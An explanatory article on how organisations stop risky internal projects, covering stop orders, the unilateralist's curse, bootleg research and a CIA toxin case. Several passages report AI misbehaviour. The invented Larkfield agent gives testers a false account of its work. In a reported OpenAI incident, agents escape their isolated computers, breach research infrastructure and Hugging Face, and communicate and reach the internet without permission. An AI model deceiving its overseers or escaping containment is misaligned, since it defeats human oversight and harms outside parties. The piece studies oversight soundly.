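# Internal oversight of risky projects pursued by units within a single organisation

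## What it means to oversee risky projects inside one organisation

Companies, government agencies and universities divide their research among many teams, and some of that research can hurt people far outside the organisation. Internal oversight is how such an organisation decides which dangerous projects its own people may start and which they must stop, and then checks that they did stop. It differs from regulation, where an outside authority sets the rules, and from agreements between rivals, where nobody can give orders to both sides. Inside one organisation somebody does have that power, but a decision to stop by one part of the organisation often leaves other parts with the means to continue, and sometimes with no clear duty to stop.

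"Organisation" here means any body under one top authority, such as a company under its board or an agency under its director. A government fits more loosely, since ministries have their own budgets and legal powers. For corporate groups, common control is a workable test. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the state's law on advanced AI, defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another. The law uses this definition when it adds up revenues to decide which developers count as large. The definition also works as a boundary for an organisation, so two sister companies with one owner are inside the same organisation even if their researchers have never met.

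A unit is a team, laboratory, division or agency with its own staff and some freedom to choose its work. The lead unit has main responsibility for a line of research, and the problem begins when it decides to stop. To bind anyone else, that decision has to become a stop order, which is an instruction that a stated kind of work must cease. A stop order has a scope, an issuer and a set of people it binds, and a weakness in any of these can allow the work to continue. A lead unit that merely drops a project has not issued a stop order, and other units learn at most that it lost interest.

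A parallel programme is work on the same problem in another unit of the same organisation. Managers often fund one so as not to depend on a single approach. A covert programme is work hidden from people in the organisation who have the right to review or stop it. It is covert even if many others know about it, as when forty engineers discuss a project at lunch but the review committee has never heard of it. A military project kept secret from the public is not covert in this sense if the proper reviewers know about it.

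### Terms from AI development

At an AI company, a stop order might cover a training run. An AI model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. A training run is a computing job that runs the model on examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts.

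Later training stages refine the model with less computing. One of them is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model tasks, scores what it does and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Because this reinforces whatever scores well, a model can learn to score highly in ways the developer did not intend. Inference is the use of a model after training, such as to answer a typed question. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, which let it carry out long tasks with little supervision. A workload is any job that runs on the company's machines, whether training or inference.

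A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The Californian law defines it as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively for the organisation that developed it. The Californian law uses "deploy" only for making a model available to third parties, so a model that only employees use is not deployed in the legal sense, although the law's definition of catastrophic risk does cover development, storage and use. A stop order that tells a company not to "deploy" a model might leave its own engineers free to run it every day.

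### Why harm can come before release

Safety testing for cars, toys and medicines concentrates on the time before sale, because the main danger is to the customer. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, gives three reasons why this approach falls short for AI: a thief can copy the weights, an employee can misuse the model, and the model may pursue goals nobody gave it, during internal use or even during training.

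The version of an AI system used inside a company is also often riskier than the one released to customers. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies internally use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permissions no customer's chatbot gets, such as changing code or launching training runs. Companies accept the added risk because the users are employees and the uses are valuable.

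This period of private use can last for months. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put it at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and did not plan to put it on general sale. Stix and colleagues expected more private use like this. A company whose models speed up its own research has a reason to keep the best ones to itself, possibly for as long as it uses them.

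When METR wrote, these were mostly warnings about the future, but one of them came true in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in internal tests of hacking skill escaped their isolated computers, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI (2026), in a separate update, said it had never intended to release, so a safety check at the point of release would never have happened. OpenAI had run the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and without the monitoring it applied to much of its other internal work. It later concluded that its newer monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The incident shows that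 such breaches can happen, but a single case is little evidence of how often they do.

### An invented example, and three situations that look alike

Larkfield is an invented AI company. Its lead research team has developed a reinforcement learning method that trains agents to work on hard tasks for days at a time. In a test, one agent finishes its task and then gives the testers a false account of how it did it. The head of the team halts the method that afternoon and tells research staff to stop using it on the company's next flagship model.

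Two other units could still continue. The product team copied the code in the spring for a customer-service agent, has booked computing time to the end of the quarter and has promised a client a working version. A four-person research group has an older copy, a small computing allowance and a theory about what went wrong that it can test only with more training. Both have reasonable grounds for continuing, and one optimistic unit is enough to undo the lead team's caution. Philosophers call this pattern the unilateralist's curse.

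A month later, someone at Larkfield is using the method again. That fact alone does not reveal whether anybody disobeyed.

The product team may have gone to the chief technology officer, explained the test result and got permission to use the method on a smaller model. This is an approved transfer, and the resulting parallel programme breaks no rule, but approving it may still be a bad decision. Much depends on whether the officer saw the whole test result, heard the lead team's objections and had the authority to overrule them. A careful officer would also ask for a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough under stated conditions.

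Alternatively, the order may have had a gap. Perhaps it mentioned only the flagship model while the product team was training a different one, or it went only to research staff, so the product team never received it. Punishing people would achieve little, since the fault lies in the wording or the distribution list.

Real pauses have limits of this kind. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models "intended for deployment". The largest planned run was on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training continued. Read literally, the two-week pause would not have covered a prototype that the company never meant to release, like the one behind the July incident. OpenAI dealt with that prototype separately.

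Warnings can fail to reach the right people, just as orders can. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Leaders in another unit, who handled a security response in early July, did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, and the tests resumed after engineers made repairs. OpenAI attributed this to weak escalation.

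The remaining possibility at Larkfield is concealment. The group of four read the order, understood that it applied to them, and carried on under another project's name. Such a covert programme is an extreme form of bootleg research, a fairly ordinary practice in which employees do research without formal approval and sometimes after a refusal.

Management scholars have mostly studied bootleg research as a source of good ideas. *Stealing Fire* (Mainemelis, 2010) uses the term "creative deviance" for an employee's violation of a manager's order to stop work on a new idea. *Going underground* (Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal, 2014) describes people in large firms who use underground projects to gain autonomy, escape accountability and delay judgement of half-formed ideas. *Mining Underground Innovation* (de Jong, Prasad and Mulhuijzen, 2023) reports that 45% of the research and development staff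 surveyed at Ford had developed projects without a manager's consent between 2018 and 2021. It also describes how Tetsuya Mizoguchi, a Toshiba executive, developed a portable computer in secret after management rejected it. The resulting laptop made Toshiba the early leader in the market. De Jong and colleagues add in MIT Sloan Management Review that many research managers do not object to such projects as long as people do their official jobs.

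The Ford figure covers any work done without consent, which is much broader than work done after a refusal, so it does not show that 45% of researchers would defy a safety order. But it does suggest that a stop order might meet resistance. Researchers who have seen colleagues praised for ignoring a "no" about laptops may need some convincing that a "no" about safety is different.

A gap can also become concealment while the work is going on. Larkfield's product team might begin training its smaller model in good faith. Then an engineer asks whether the order covers it, and the team's manager decides not to ask anyone who could answer. From that day the manager is hiding the work, even though the work itself has not changed.

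### What a project needs in order to continue

However the method survives at Larkfield, the unit that continues it needs four things, and oversight can act on each of them.

| Need | What Larkfield's other units have | Where oversight can act |
|---|---|---|
| People | Engineers and researchers who know the method | Naming everyone whom the order binds; moving staff to other work |
| Materials or code | Copies of the code, and any weights already trained with it | Finding the copies; restricting access; recording who opens them |
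| Money or computing | Booked computing time; a small research allowance | Approving workloads one by one; comparing actual use with approved projects |
| Permission or secrecy | A sympathetic executive, or a project name that nobody checks | Sending requests to reviewers who know about the stop; auditing records; protecting staff who report |

People are hard to control in that nobody can make them forget a method, but an organisation can give them other work. After the July incident, OpenAI moved staff onto security, safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). People are also a risk to a covert programme, since each new recruit might report it.

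How well an organisation can control materials depends on the field. A biological laboratory can lock a freezer and count the vials. Source code is much harder to recall, because anyone with access can make a perfect copy in seconds. Model weights are a more promising target for control. OpenAI, for example, deactivated and encrypted its prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. A stop order that ends work on a model but doesn't secure its weights removes only part of the danger. As METR had pointed out, stopping the use of a model ends the risks that come from use, but a thief can still steal the stored weights.

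An AI company can probably measure its use of computing better than anything else. OpenAI paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then examined each workload before letting it resume. Many were still paused in mid-August. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run but kept some smaller experimental ones paused.

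This approach is weakest at catching small jobs. A pre-training run on tens of thousands of chips is hard to miss, but refining an existing model can be cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. Larkfield's group of four could fit work of that size into its normal allowance without visibly changing the monthly totals.

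A unit that cannot get permission for risky work may be tempted to do it in secret. Requests for permission go to a review body, a committee or officer whose approval or advice a unit must obtain before risky work starts, continues or leads to a release. Such a body is of little use if the product team's request reaches someone who has never heard of the lead team's test. OpenAI's changes after July included clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

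A review body can do little by itself about a project kept secret, because nobody sends it a request to review. Finding such projects takes people who look without being asked, such as internal auditors and colleagues who are willing to speak up. Internal auditors check whether controls work and report to the board independently of the managers they check. At Larkfield, the computing records would list the group's jobs under the borrowed project name, and somebody who really works on that project might wonder why its allowance keeps running out early.

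## Why one unit continues when another stops

An organisation with several units will tend to continue some projects it ought to have stopped, even if everyone in it is careful and wants the same thing. Another unit at Larkfield could therefore carry on with the method that the lead team halted without being any more reckless than that team. Ambition and stubbornness make this more likely.

### The unilateralist's curse

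*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can start something that affects everybody. All the members want to act only if the result would be good overall, but each has to estimate how good it would be, and some estimates come out too high. Because any member can go ahead alone, the highest estimate determines whether someone acts, and the highest of many estimates is usually an overestimate. The name echoes the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overrates an item wins it and pays too much.

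One historical case is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have brought them to the country, but almost nobody did. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two to hunt, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose a project has a true value V*, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each unit perceives V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the total is above zero. Call p the probability that a unit mistakes a harmful project for a good one. A unit then declines with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all n units decline with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability that at least one goes ahead is

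1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1) and the project is worth −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. A unit wrongly goes ahead only if its error exceeds +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one unit goes ahead is 29% with two units, about 50% with four and 58% with five. At Larkfield, the lead team has already declined and two others could continue, so the relevant figure would be 29%.

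The result depends heavily on who has to agree. The table applies the same assumptions to five units under different rules. It also covers a good project, worth +1, because a rule that stops everything would otherwise look perfect.

| Rule for five units | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) gets blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one unit can proceed | 58% | 0.01% |
| One named unit decides for all | 16% | 16% |
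| A majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| The units average their estimates | 1% | 1% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority errs only if at least three of the five units overestimate at once, so its error rate is much lower.

The curse is weaker for projects that are clearly very harmful. If the true value is −2, the chance that at least one of five independent units goes ahead is only 11%. But this chance depends on how large the harm is compared with the errors in the units' estimates. People can judge a familiar hazard fairly accurately, but their estimates for a new technology may vary so widely that even a very harmful project can look good to someone.

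### What changes inside a real organisation

The model's least realistic assumption is that units make independent errors. Units of one company read the same test reports and listen to the same chief executive, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If half the variance in each unit's error comes from a source common to all five, the errors of any two units have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that at least one unit goes ahead with the project worth −1 then drops from 58% to about 41%. If all five make exactly the same error, the chance is 16%, the same as for a single unit.

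Correlation makes voting less reliable, however. At a correlation of 0.5, the majority's error rate rises from 3% to about 11%, and when everybody thinks alike it is 16%. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru. A vote there would count the guru's opinion many times. Similarly, five signatures on an approval form are worth little more than one if all five signatories relied on the same briefing.

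Career incentives can bias a unit towards continuing. Suppose that a unit expects promotions and praise if a project succeeds, so it overlooks half a point of harm and approves any project it estimates to be worth more than −0.5. Its chance of approving the project worth −1 roughly doubles, to 31%. With five such units, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 84%, and a majority vote would still approve the project 17% of the time. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier draft of the paper, treats optimism and self-interest as separate from the curse, since they would also affect a lone decision-maker. The distinction is fair in theory, but an organisation usually has to deal with both these biases and the curse, and each makes the other worse.

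The formula also covers a case in which only one team wants the project. Suppose Larkfield's product team needs approval from any one of five executives, each of whom would wrongly approve a harmful plan 16% of the time. If the team asks each in turn until one agrees, it gets a harmful plan approved 58% of the time, even though every executive gives an honest opinion. Bostrom and colleagues notice the same problem between countries, where a project goes ahead in whichever nation rates it most highly if everyone defers to national law. An organisation can address this fairly easily by attaching any refusal to the proposal, so that the next executive knows a colleague said no and has to explain why the colleague was wrong.

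### Remedies

Talking may settle some disagreements between units. If Larkfield's lead team shows the other units the agent's false report and the logs behind it, they may agree with the lead team. Bostrom and colleagues put discussion first among their remedies but don't expect it to be enough, because well-informed people often still disagree after a long discussion, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous.

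A unit that cannot consult the others can still be more careful by considering, before it acts alone, why none of them has acted. If they had the same chance and declined, its own estimate is probably the highest in the group, and so probably too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much to allow for this, assuming that harmful and beneficial projects are equally common and that their values are spread around zero about as widely as the errors in the estimates. A unit should then act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two units, or above 1 when there are four. With the higher threshold, the chance that any of four units goes ahead with the project worth −1 falls from about 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

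*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another online essay, applies this reasoning to scientists who must decide separately whether to publish a risky paper. A scientist's choice matters only if all the others stay silent, and their silence suggests that they think publication is a mistake. So she should stay silent too, even if she privately favours publishing. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent whatever they think, and their silence no longer reveals anything. Each scientist might as well trust her own judgement, but if they all do, silence becomes informative again. The solution is an equilibrium in which scientists who favour publication publish only some of the time.

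If 15 scientists each have a 75% chance of being right, then in equilibrium a scientist with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then has about a 43% chance of appearing, compared with 99% if they all simply followed their own impressions and under 2% if they voted. Individual reasoning of this kind therefore helps a good deal but is still far worse than a vote. It also requires each scientist to know roughly how many others are in the same position, and an engineer at Larkfield with a deadline is unlikely to do the calculation.

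The remaining remedy is deference, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Members of the group may still believe the project is a good idea, but they leave the decision to somebody else. Almost any rule about who decides would help. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, and in the table it would cut the error rate from 58% to 16%. An organisation can choose a better rule by giving the decision to the lead unit, which presumably knows the most, or to a review body whose members don't all depend on the lead unit for their information.

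If there is a vote, somebody has to decide who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues first consider a vote among those able to carry out the project, but note that people who thought the project was bad may never have developed that ability, or may have let it lapse. A stop order can cause the same problem. A lead unit that stops work, deletes its copies and moves its staff elsewhere has given up its ability to continue. If only units with working code can vote a year later, the decision excludes the people who stopped for safety reasons and rests entirely with those who kept their copies.

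### How people decide in experiments

The model assumes that people act on their own estimates, but real people might be wiser or more timid than that. Lewis, Allen and colleagues tested this assumption in *It Only Takes One* (2024), with 1,518 participants in eight main experiments and another 847 in three supplementary ones. Some experiments presented scenarios to people who might face such choices at work, including elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers, judges and AI researchers. In others, members of the public played economic games. Participants shared a goal but had different information about whether an action would further it, and any one of them could impose the action on the rest. A real case motivated the work. One team synthesised the genome of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published it, so the information became available whatever other researchers thought of the risk.

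Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. People often imposed an action when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, without allowing for what others might know. This mistake produces the curse. But people also disliked the thought of being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes held back from an action that looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. Fear of responsibility reduced this excess only when few people could impose the action and they knew the stakes were high.

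In one of the games, a reward is in one of two boxes, chosen at random. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on box B. Each player receives a private hint that points to a box and has a known chance of being right, between 51% and 100%. In a large group, a player should insist on box B only if their hint for it is very strong, because if everyone acts on moderate hints, somebody will nearly always have a misleading one.

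Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of this game, includes a rough fit to the experimental data. In the fit, players in a group of three insist on box B once they are about 76% confident, which is close to the best policy. In a group of forty they require about 77%, when they should require about 96%. Increasing the reward from one cent to a dollar raises the confidence they require by about four percentage points. These figures are a modeller's approximations, not measured results, but they suggest that the curse gets worse with group size because people barely adjust to the number of others who could act.

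The scenario studies share the usual weakness that people may not act as they predict, and a dollar is a small stake. Still, the finding about small groups has a practical use. If only two named people can restart a halted project, and both know what went wrong in the test, each will feel responsible for the decision, whereas probably none of them would if forty team leaders could restart it.

### When the doubters leave

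People join and leave units, which the discussion so far has ignored, and those who leave a risky project have often lost faith in it. *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations* (Gieczewski and Kosterina, 2023) models how such departures affect an organisation's willingness to stop.

In the model, an organisation tries a risky project that may be good or bad. A good project produces successes at random times, while a bad one produces none. The members start with different opinions about which it is, and each can leave at any moment for a known payoff elsewhere. The member with the median opinion decides whether to continue or switch to a safe project. The longer the project goes without a success, the more pessimistic everybody becomes, so one would expect the organisation to give up eventually.

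A unit may never stop its risky project, because its most pessimistic members keep leaving and the median shifts towards the optimists. Gieczewski and Kosterina give an example in which a good risky project pays 6 on average, the safe project pays 1.725 and leaving pays 1. Initial opinions are spread evenly from certainty that the project is bad to certainty that it is good. Members leave if they put the chance of a good project below one in six, because 6 times that chance is less than the 1 they get by leaving.

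At the start, the median member thinks there is a 58% chance that the project is good. Suppose the project then goes without a success for so long that a good project would have had three on average. The original median member now puts the chance at about 7% and has already left, while the median among those who remain is 31%. That median never falls below 29%, however long the failure lasts, and at 29% the median member still values continuing (about 1.89) more than the safe project. The organisation therefore never stops, even though nearly all the original members would consider the project hopeless on this evidence.

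An organisation is more likely to continue a risky project when its members are patient, when many of them start out optimistic and when leaving is attractive. If the payoff elsewhere is close enough to that of the safe project, the organisation never stops, whatever the initial spread of opinion, because people who would have voted for the safe project have little reason to stay.

Gieczewski and Kosterina see the pattern in Theranos, an American start-up that spent ten years and more than a hundred million dollars on a machine meant to run hundreds of medical tests on a drop of blood. New employees and board members arrived enthusiastic, became disillusioned and left. The board once nearly removed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, but too many of her critics had already left for them to form a majority. The company eventually launched inaccurate and fraudulent tests.

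Employees of most companies do not vote on projects, so the model fits a start-up or a self-governing research group better than a large firm with a strong chief executive. It also concerns projects that fail to deliver, whereas a dangerous AI method may deliver very well. But who joins and leaves a unit matters for safety even where nobody votes. If Larkfield's worried engineers transfer out of the product team, the team loses the people most likely to question the work or report it. Managers will then hear fewer objections and may conclude that the problem has gone away.

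Share trading may correct this. In a version of the model for a publicly traded firm, the optimists cannot keep holding all the shares of a company that continues to fail. The price drops, and pessimists eventually buy control and end the project. This works because shareholders lose money when the project fails, and the share price is a much weaker warning if the loss falls on somebody else.

### Research without permission

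None of these models involves disobedience. For that, one has to turn to the studies of bootleg research.

Criscuolo and colleagues provide the most detailed figures, from their study of a large multinational they call Neptune. Its researchers had no free time for personal projects, and managers audited their hours. Criscuolo and colleagues interviewed 25 senior technical staff and 10 research managers, then surveyed all 600 senior scientists and engineers. They received 408 responses, 238 of them complete enough to analyse. On average, respondents reported spending 14% of their time on unofficial projects.

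This seems to have benefited them. Each year a committee of managers gave some researchers a top rating for innovation. The rating determined pay and promotion, and 24% of the sample had one. Researchers whose past bootlegging time was one standard deviation higher, at 23% of the working week rather than 14%, were 17% more likely to have a top rating. With a broader measure of bootleg activity, the difference was 6%. The benefit appeared only among people whose colleagues also bootlegged or whose units already had a good record of innovation. So bootlegging is partly a habit of the unit. Somebody who joins a team where everyone has a side project learns how to run one and how to disclose it later.

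Neptune's researchers avoided asking managers for permission because, one said, managers are averse to risk and "all say no". Another said that he and a colleague took a product idea to management and were told it would never work. They made the product by hand and gave it to people living nearby. When management turned them down again, they showed that nine of the ten people who had tried it loved it. The engineer said that data "changes the whole power balance". Others also went from a small sample to a prototype and a consumer test, and told the organisation only when the results looked good.

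This is a sensible way to treat a half-formed idea for an ordinary product, but for dangerous research the review comes too late. By the time the reviewers hear of the project, the team has already done the experiment that they might have wanted to prevent.

Partway through the study, Neptune introduced stricter selection of early ideas. Average bootlegging time fell, and researchers who still increased theirs were less likely to get a top rating. Tighter rules appear to reduce unofficial work, but Criscuolo and colleagues had no comparison group unaffected by the change, and they warn against generalising from a single firm.

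The Ford study behind the 45% figure gives a better idea of where the time comes from. The researchers interviewed 39 employees in Germany, then surveyed staff there and in Britain. According to MIT Sloan Management Review (2023), 929 of 3,703 people responded (25%). They described 420 underground projects and 479 formal ones. Because three-quarters did not respond, the true share of bootleggers could be well above or below 45%. Max Mulhuijzen, one of the researchers, explains in Utrecht University's *Underground innovation* that most bootleggers used slack within working hours, and that it was often unclear how much their supervisors knew. Some entered an official innovation challenge and spent the hours it earned them on something else, and one pretended to be extremely busy.

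Not all employees with hidden projects want them to be discovered. *The nature of underground innovation* (De Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann, 2025) divides these projects by purpose. Missionary projects aim to change what the company does. User projects solve a problem in the employee's own work, as when a Ford trainee connected a test to a phone app, cut it from five hours to five minutes and told nobody. Exploratory projects satisfy curiosity. Employees with missionary projects eventually have to reveal them, because the company cannot adopt something it doesn't know about. The others don't have this reason to reveal their projects, which may stay hidden for good.

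This difference in motive matters for a stop order. Larkfield's product team needs a customer and a launch, so its work will eventually surface. The group of four wants to test a theory about what went wrong, which is a more innocent motive but more likely to leave a dangerous project hidden.

The evidence is mixed on whether giving employees an official outlet for their ideas reduces bootlegging. Ford had a system for collecting suggestions, but half the employees had not heard of it and the other half ignored it. The researchers recommended a simpler one. Globocnik, Peña Häufler and Salomo (2022), in *Organizational Antecedents to Bootlegging and Consequences for the Newness of the Innovation Portfolio*, surveyed 930 people in 124 firms. Firms that supported employees' own ideas, through such systems and through personal backing from managers, had more bootlegging, while firms whose senior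 managers took part in innovation had less. Both findings may be right, because projects stay hidden when nobody uses the outlet, but an outlet that works well produces more ideas than the firm can approve, and some employees pursue theirs anyway. Globocnik and colleagues regard bootlegging mostly as a benefit, because firms with more of it also had more novel products in development.

Toshiba's laptop is the strongest example in support of that view. Mizoguchi built it in defiance of management while working in the mainframe division, which had little to do with portable computers, at a time when personal computers were large desktop machines. The laptop came out in 1985. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, laptops now outsell desktop computers by more than four to one, so management's refusal would have been an expensive mistake had it stood.

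The kind of mistake matters, though. Toshiba's managers doubted that people would buy a portable computer. If they had been right, poor sales would have shown it within a year or two, and the company would have lost some engineering time and money without anyone outside noticing.

### The case for letting people act alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* extends the lesson of cases like Toshiba's to history as a whole. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made colleagues wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. The essay mainly argues that most pressures on an individual already favour conformity. Dissenters lose friends, funding and promotions, and in some times and places their lives. A general rule against acting alone would add to these pressures. The essay recommends arguing about the specific harm a project might do instead of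 invoking such a rule.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that a principle of conformity might have done more harm than good historically, although they suspect that people remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They reply that the unilateralist's curse may have offset an opposite bias, an excessive respect for authority. The offset is no longer useful if that respect has faded, as they think it has in science, where prizes go to whoever is first. In their 2013 draft, they say more bluntly that it is embarrassing that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they add that it would help a criminal cartel stick together.

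The disagreement is partly about whether too much caution or too little is the stronger bias in a given place, and this can vary within one company. Neptune's complaints about cautious managers suggest an organisation that rejected projects too often. A research laboratory racing its rivals may well approve them too often.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but argues that it often doesn't matter, because society already has safeguards against excessive optimism. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to detect them. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs who try things that most people think will fail. Armstrong expects the curse to do real damage in very rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where no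 such safeguards exist. For rare disasters, Armstrong gives the example of research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. When critics challenged this work, the researchers turned to internal reviews and to reviewers with similar priorities, a process designed for ordinary research problems. Armstrong expected future AI to belong in all three categories.

A fairly good test for an internal project is therefore to ask what would catch the mistake if the unit turned out to be wrong. For Toshiba's laptop, it was the market. For Larkfield's product team, it might be a review before release, provided the danger comes only with release, though the Hugging Face break-in showed that it can come earlier.

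Overcorrecting is also a danger. If any unit can block a project, the most pessimistic one decides, and worthwhile projects can be stopped. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The last row of the table shows that when all five units must agree, they block a project worth +1 more than half the time. At Larkfield, that could include a security repair or the experiment that would explain why the agent gave a false report. Units that cannot get anything approved may also stop asking, as some of Neptune's researchers did.

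An organisation could limit the damage by separating a pause from a permanent refusal. Any unit could halt risky work for a few days, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and a review body that hears both sides would make the longer decision. No single unit could then end a good project out of pessimism or restart a bad one out of optimism.

### When the harm falls on outsiders

The case for autonomy rests mostly on average results. A hundred small side projects can fail and the company can still profit overall if one more produces a successful laptop. This reasoning holds if each failure is small, the company itself bears the loss, and somebody notices in time to stop. A project that could harm people outside the organisation may meet none of these conditions. The unit and its employer receive the gains while outsiders bear the losses, and a single failure may outweigh every earlier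 success.

The field studies cannot settle whether bootlegging is worthwhile in such cases, because neither counted harm to the public. Criscuolo and colleagues measured innovation ratings, and Globocnik and colleagues measured the newness of products. Criscuolo and colleagues also define bootlegging as work intended to benefit the company, and they exclude acts that violate society's norms. A unit that ignored public harm when deciding whether to continue would be making the same error as the units in the example about careers, but they overlooked only half a point of harm, whereas here the harm overlooked has no upper limit.

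Bostrom and colleagues reach a similar point by asking who should vote. If two of the three people able to carry out a project favour it, but almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it, a vote among the three seems a poor guide to what is right. Within a company, this supports having a review body with some members from outside the units concerned, and perhaps from outside the company. The practical limit, as Bostrom and colleagues note in their draft, is that outsiders can hardly judge whether to release dangerous knowledge unless somebody first tells them what it is.

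But counting outsiders does not always favour caution. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it, but many of the people affected by the war would have voted for it. Semmelweis and Tubman also acted on behalf of people who had no say in the decision. The strongest examples of justified defiance are of this kind, and they give little support to a unit that secretly continues a project that puts other people at risk. A Larkfield engineer who reports the group of four to the review committee is also acting alone, but she is bringing in people whom the group is excluding from the decision.

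## How stopped government programmes continued in other hands

Some of the best records of work that continued after an order to stop it come from governments, because legislators, inspectors and historians eventually got to read the files. In the clearest breach, three specialists at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept a poison that the president had told the government to destroy. In two other cases, one American and one Swedish, lawmakers imposed a ban but allowed some related work, and people continued within those limits or slightly beyond them. In a fourth case, South Korean scientists enriched uranium in breach of a duty to report such work, although no stop order is known to have covered it.

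### The CIA's shellfish toxin

Under an agreement dating from 1952, the Army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, developed and stored poisons for the CIA. One was a toxin that builds up in shellfish when they eat certain plankton. The CIA wanted it for suicide devices, and the pilot Gary Powers carried some, hidden in a silver dollar, on the spy flight over the Soviet Union that ended in his capture in 1960. By the late 1960s the project involved little more than keeping a stockpile.

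On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and asked the Defense Department for plans to dispose of the stocks. He left open what to do about toxins, which are chemicals that living things produce. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified papers, shows that Nixon's science adviser and a member of the National Security Council staff both wanted to class toxins as chemicals. In a public announcement on 14 February 1970 and a secret memorandum six days later, Nixon renounced stockpiling toxins, whether produced biologically or by chemical synthesis. The memorandum's recipients included CIA director Richard Helms.

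Five years later a Senate committee under Frank Church tried to find out how far down the order had been passed. According to the hearings, published as *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976), Helms thought he would have passed the memorandum to his deputy for operations, Thomas Karamessines, but probably no further, because the White House wanted the CIA to restrict such papers tightly. The two men gave their instructions orally to Sidney Gottlieb, the head of the Technical Services Division. Nathan Gordon, whose chemistry branch looked after the CIA's interest in the poisons, ranked below Gottlieb and his deputy.

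Gordon told the Church Committee that he never saw the memorandum and never received an order to destroy anything. He knew of the president's policy from the newspapers. By contrast, Edward Schantz, a scientist at the Army's Fort Detrick who had purified much of the toxin, told the committee that staff there had the policy's text explained to them and that it unquestionably covered shellfish toxin.

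Gordon realised that the announcement might affect the CIA's stock. On 16 February 1970, two days after the announcement, he dictated a memorandum for Karamessines to sign and send to Helms. It covered the CIA's holdings at Fort Detrick, including the shellfish toxin, which the Army was about to destroy, and offered the option of moving them to a private laboratory. Gottlieb rejected the option and did not forward the memorandum. Helms and Karamessines both testified that they never saw it. Gordon then went to Fort Detrick, ended the project and told the Army to do as it liked with the CIA's materials.

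According to Gordon, someone at Fort Detrick telephoned a few days later and offered to return the CIA's five grams of toxin before the Army listed it for destruction. Gordon discussed the offer with his project officer and a consultant, and they accepted. They reasoned that the toxin had taken years of expensive work to produce and that the CIA might want it one day. They also reasoned that it was a chemical, not a biological agent, and that the president's order concerned military programmes, while the CIA was not part of the military. None of them consulted a lawyer, and they had no review committee of the kind that biological laboratories later acquired.

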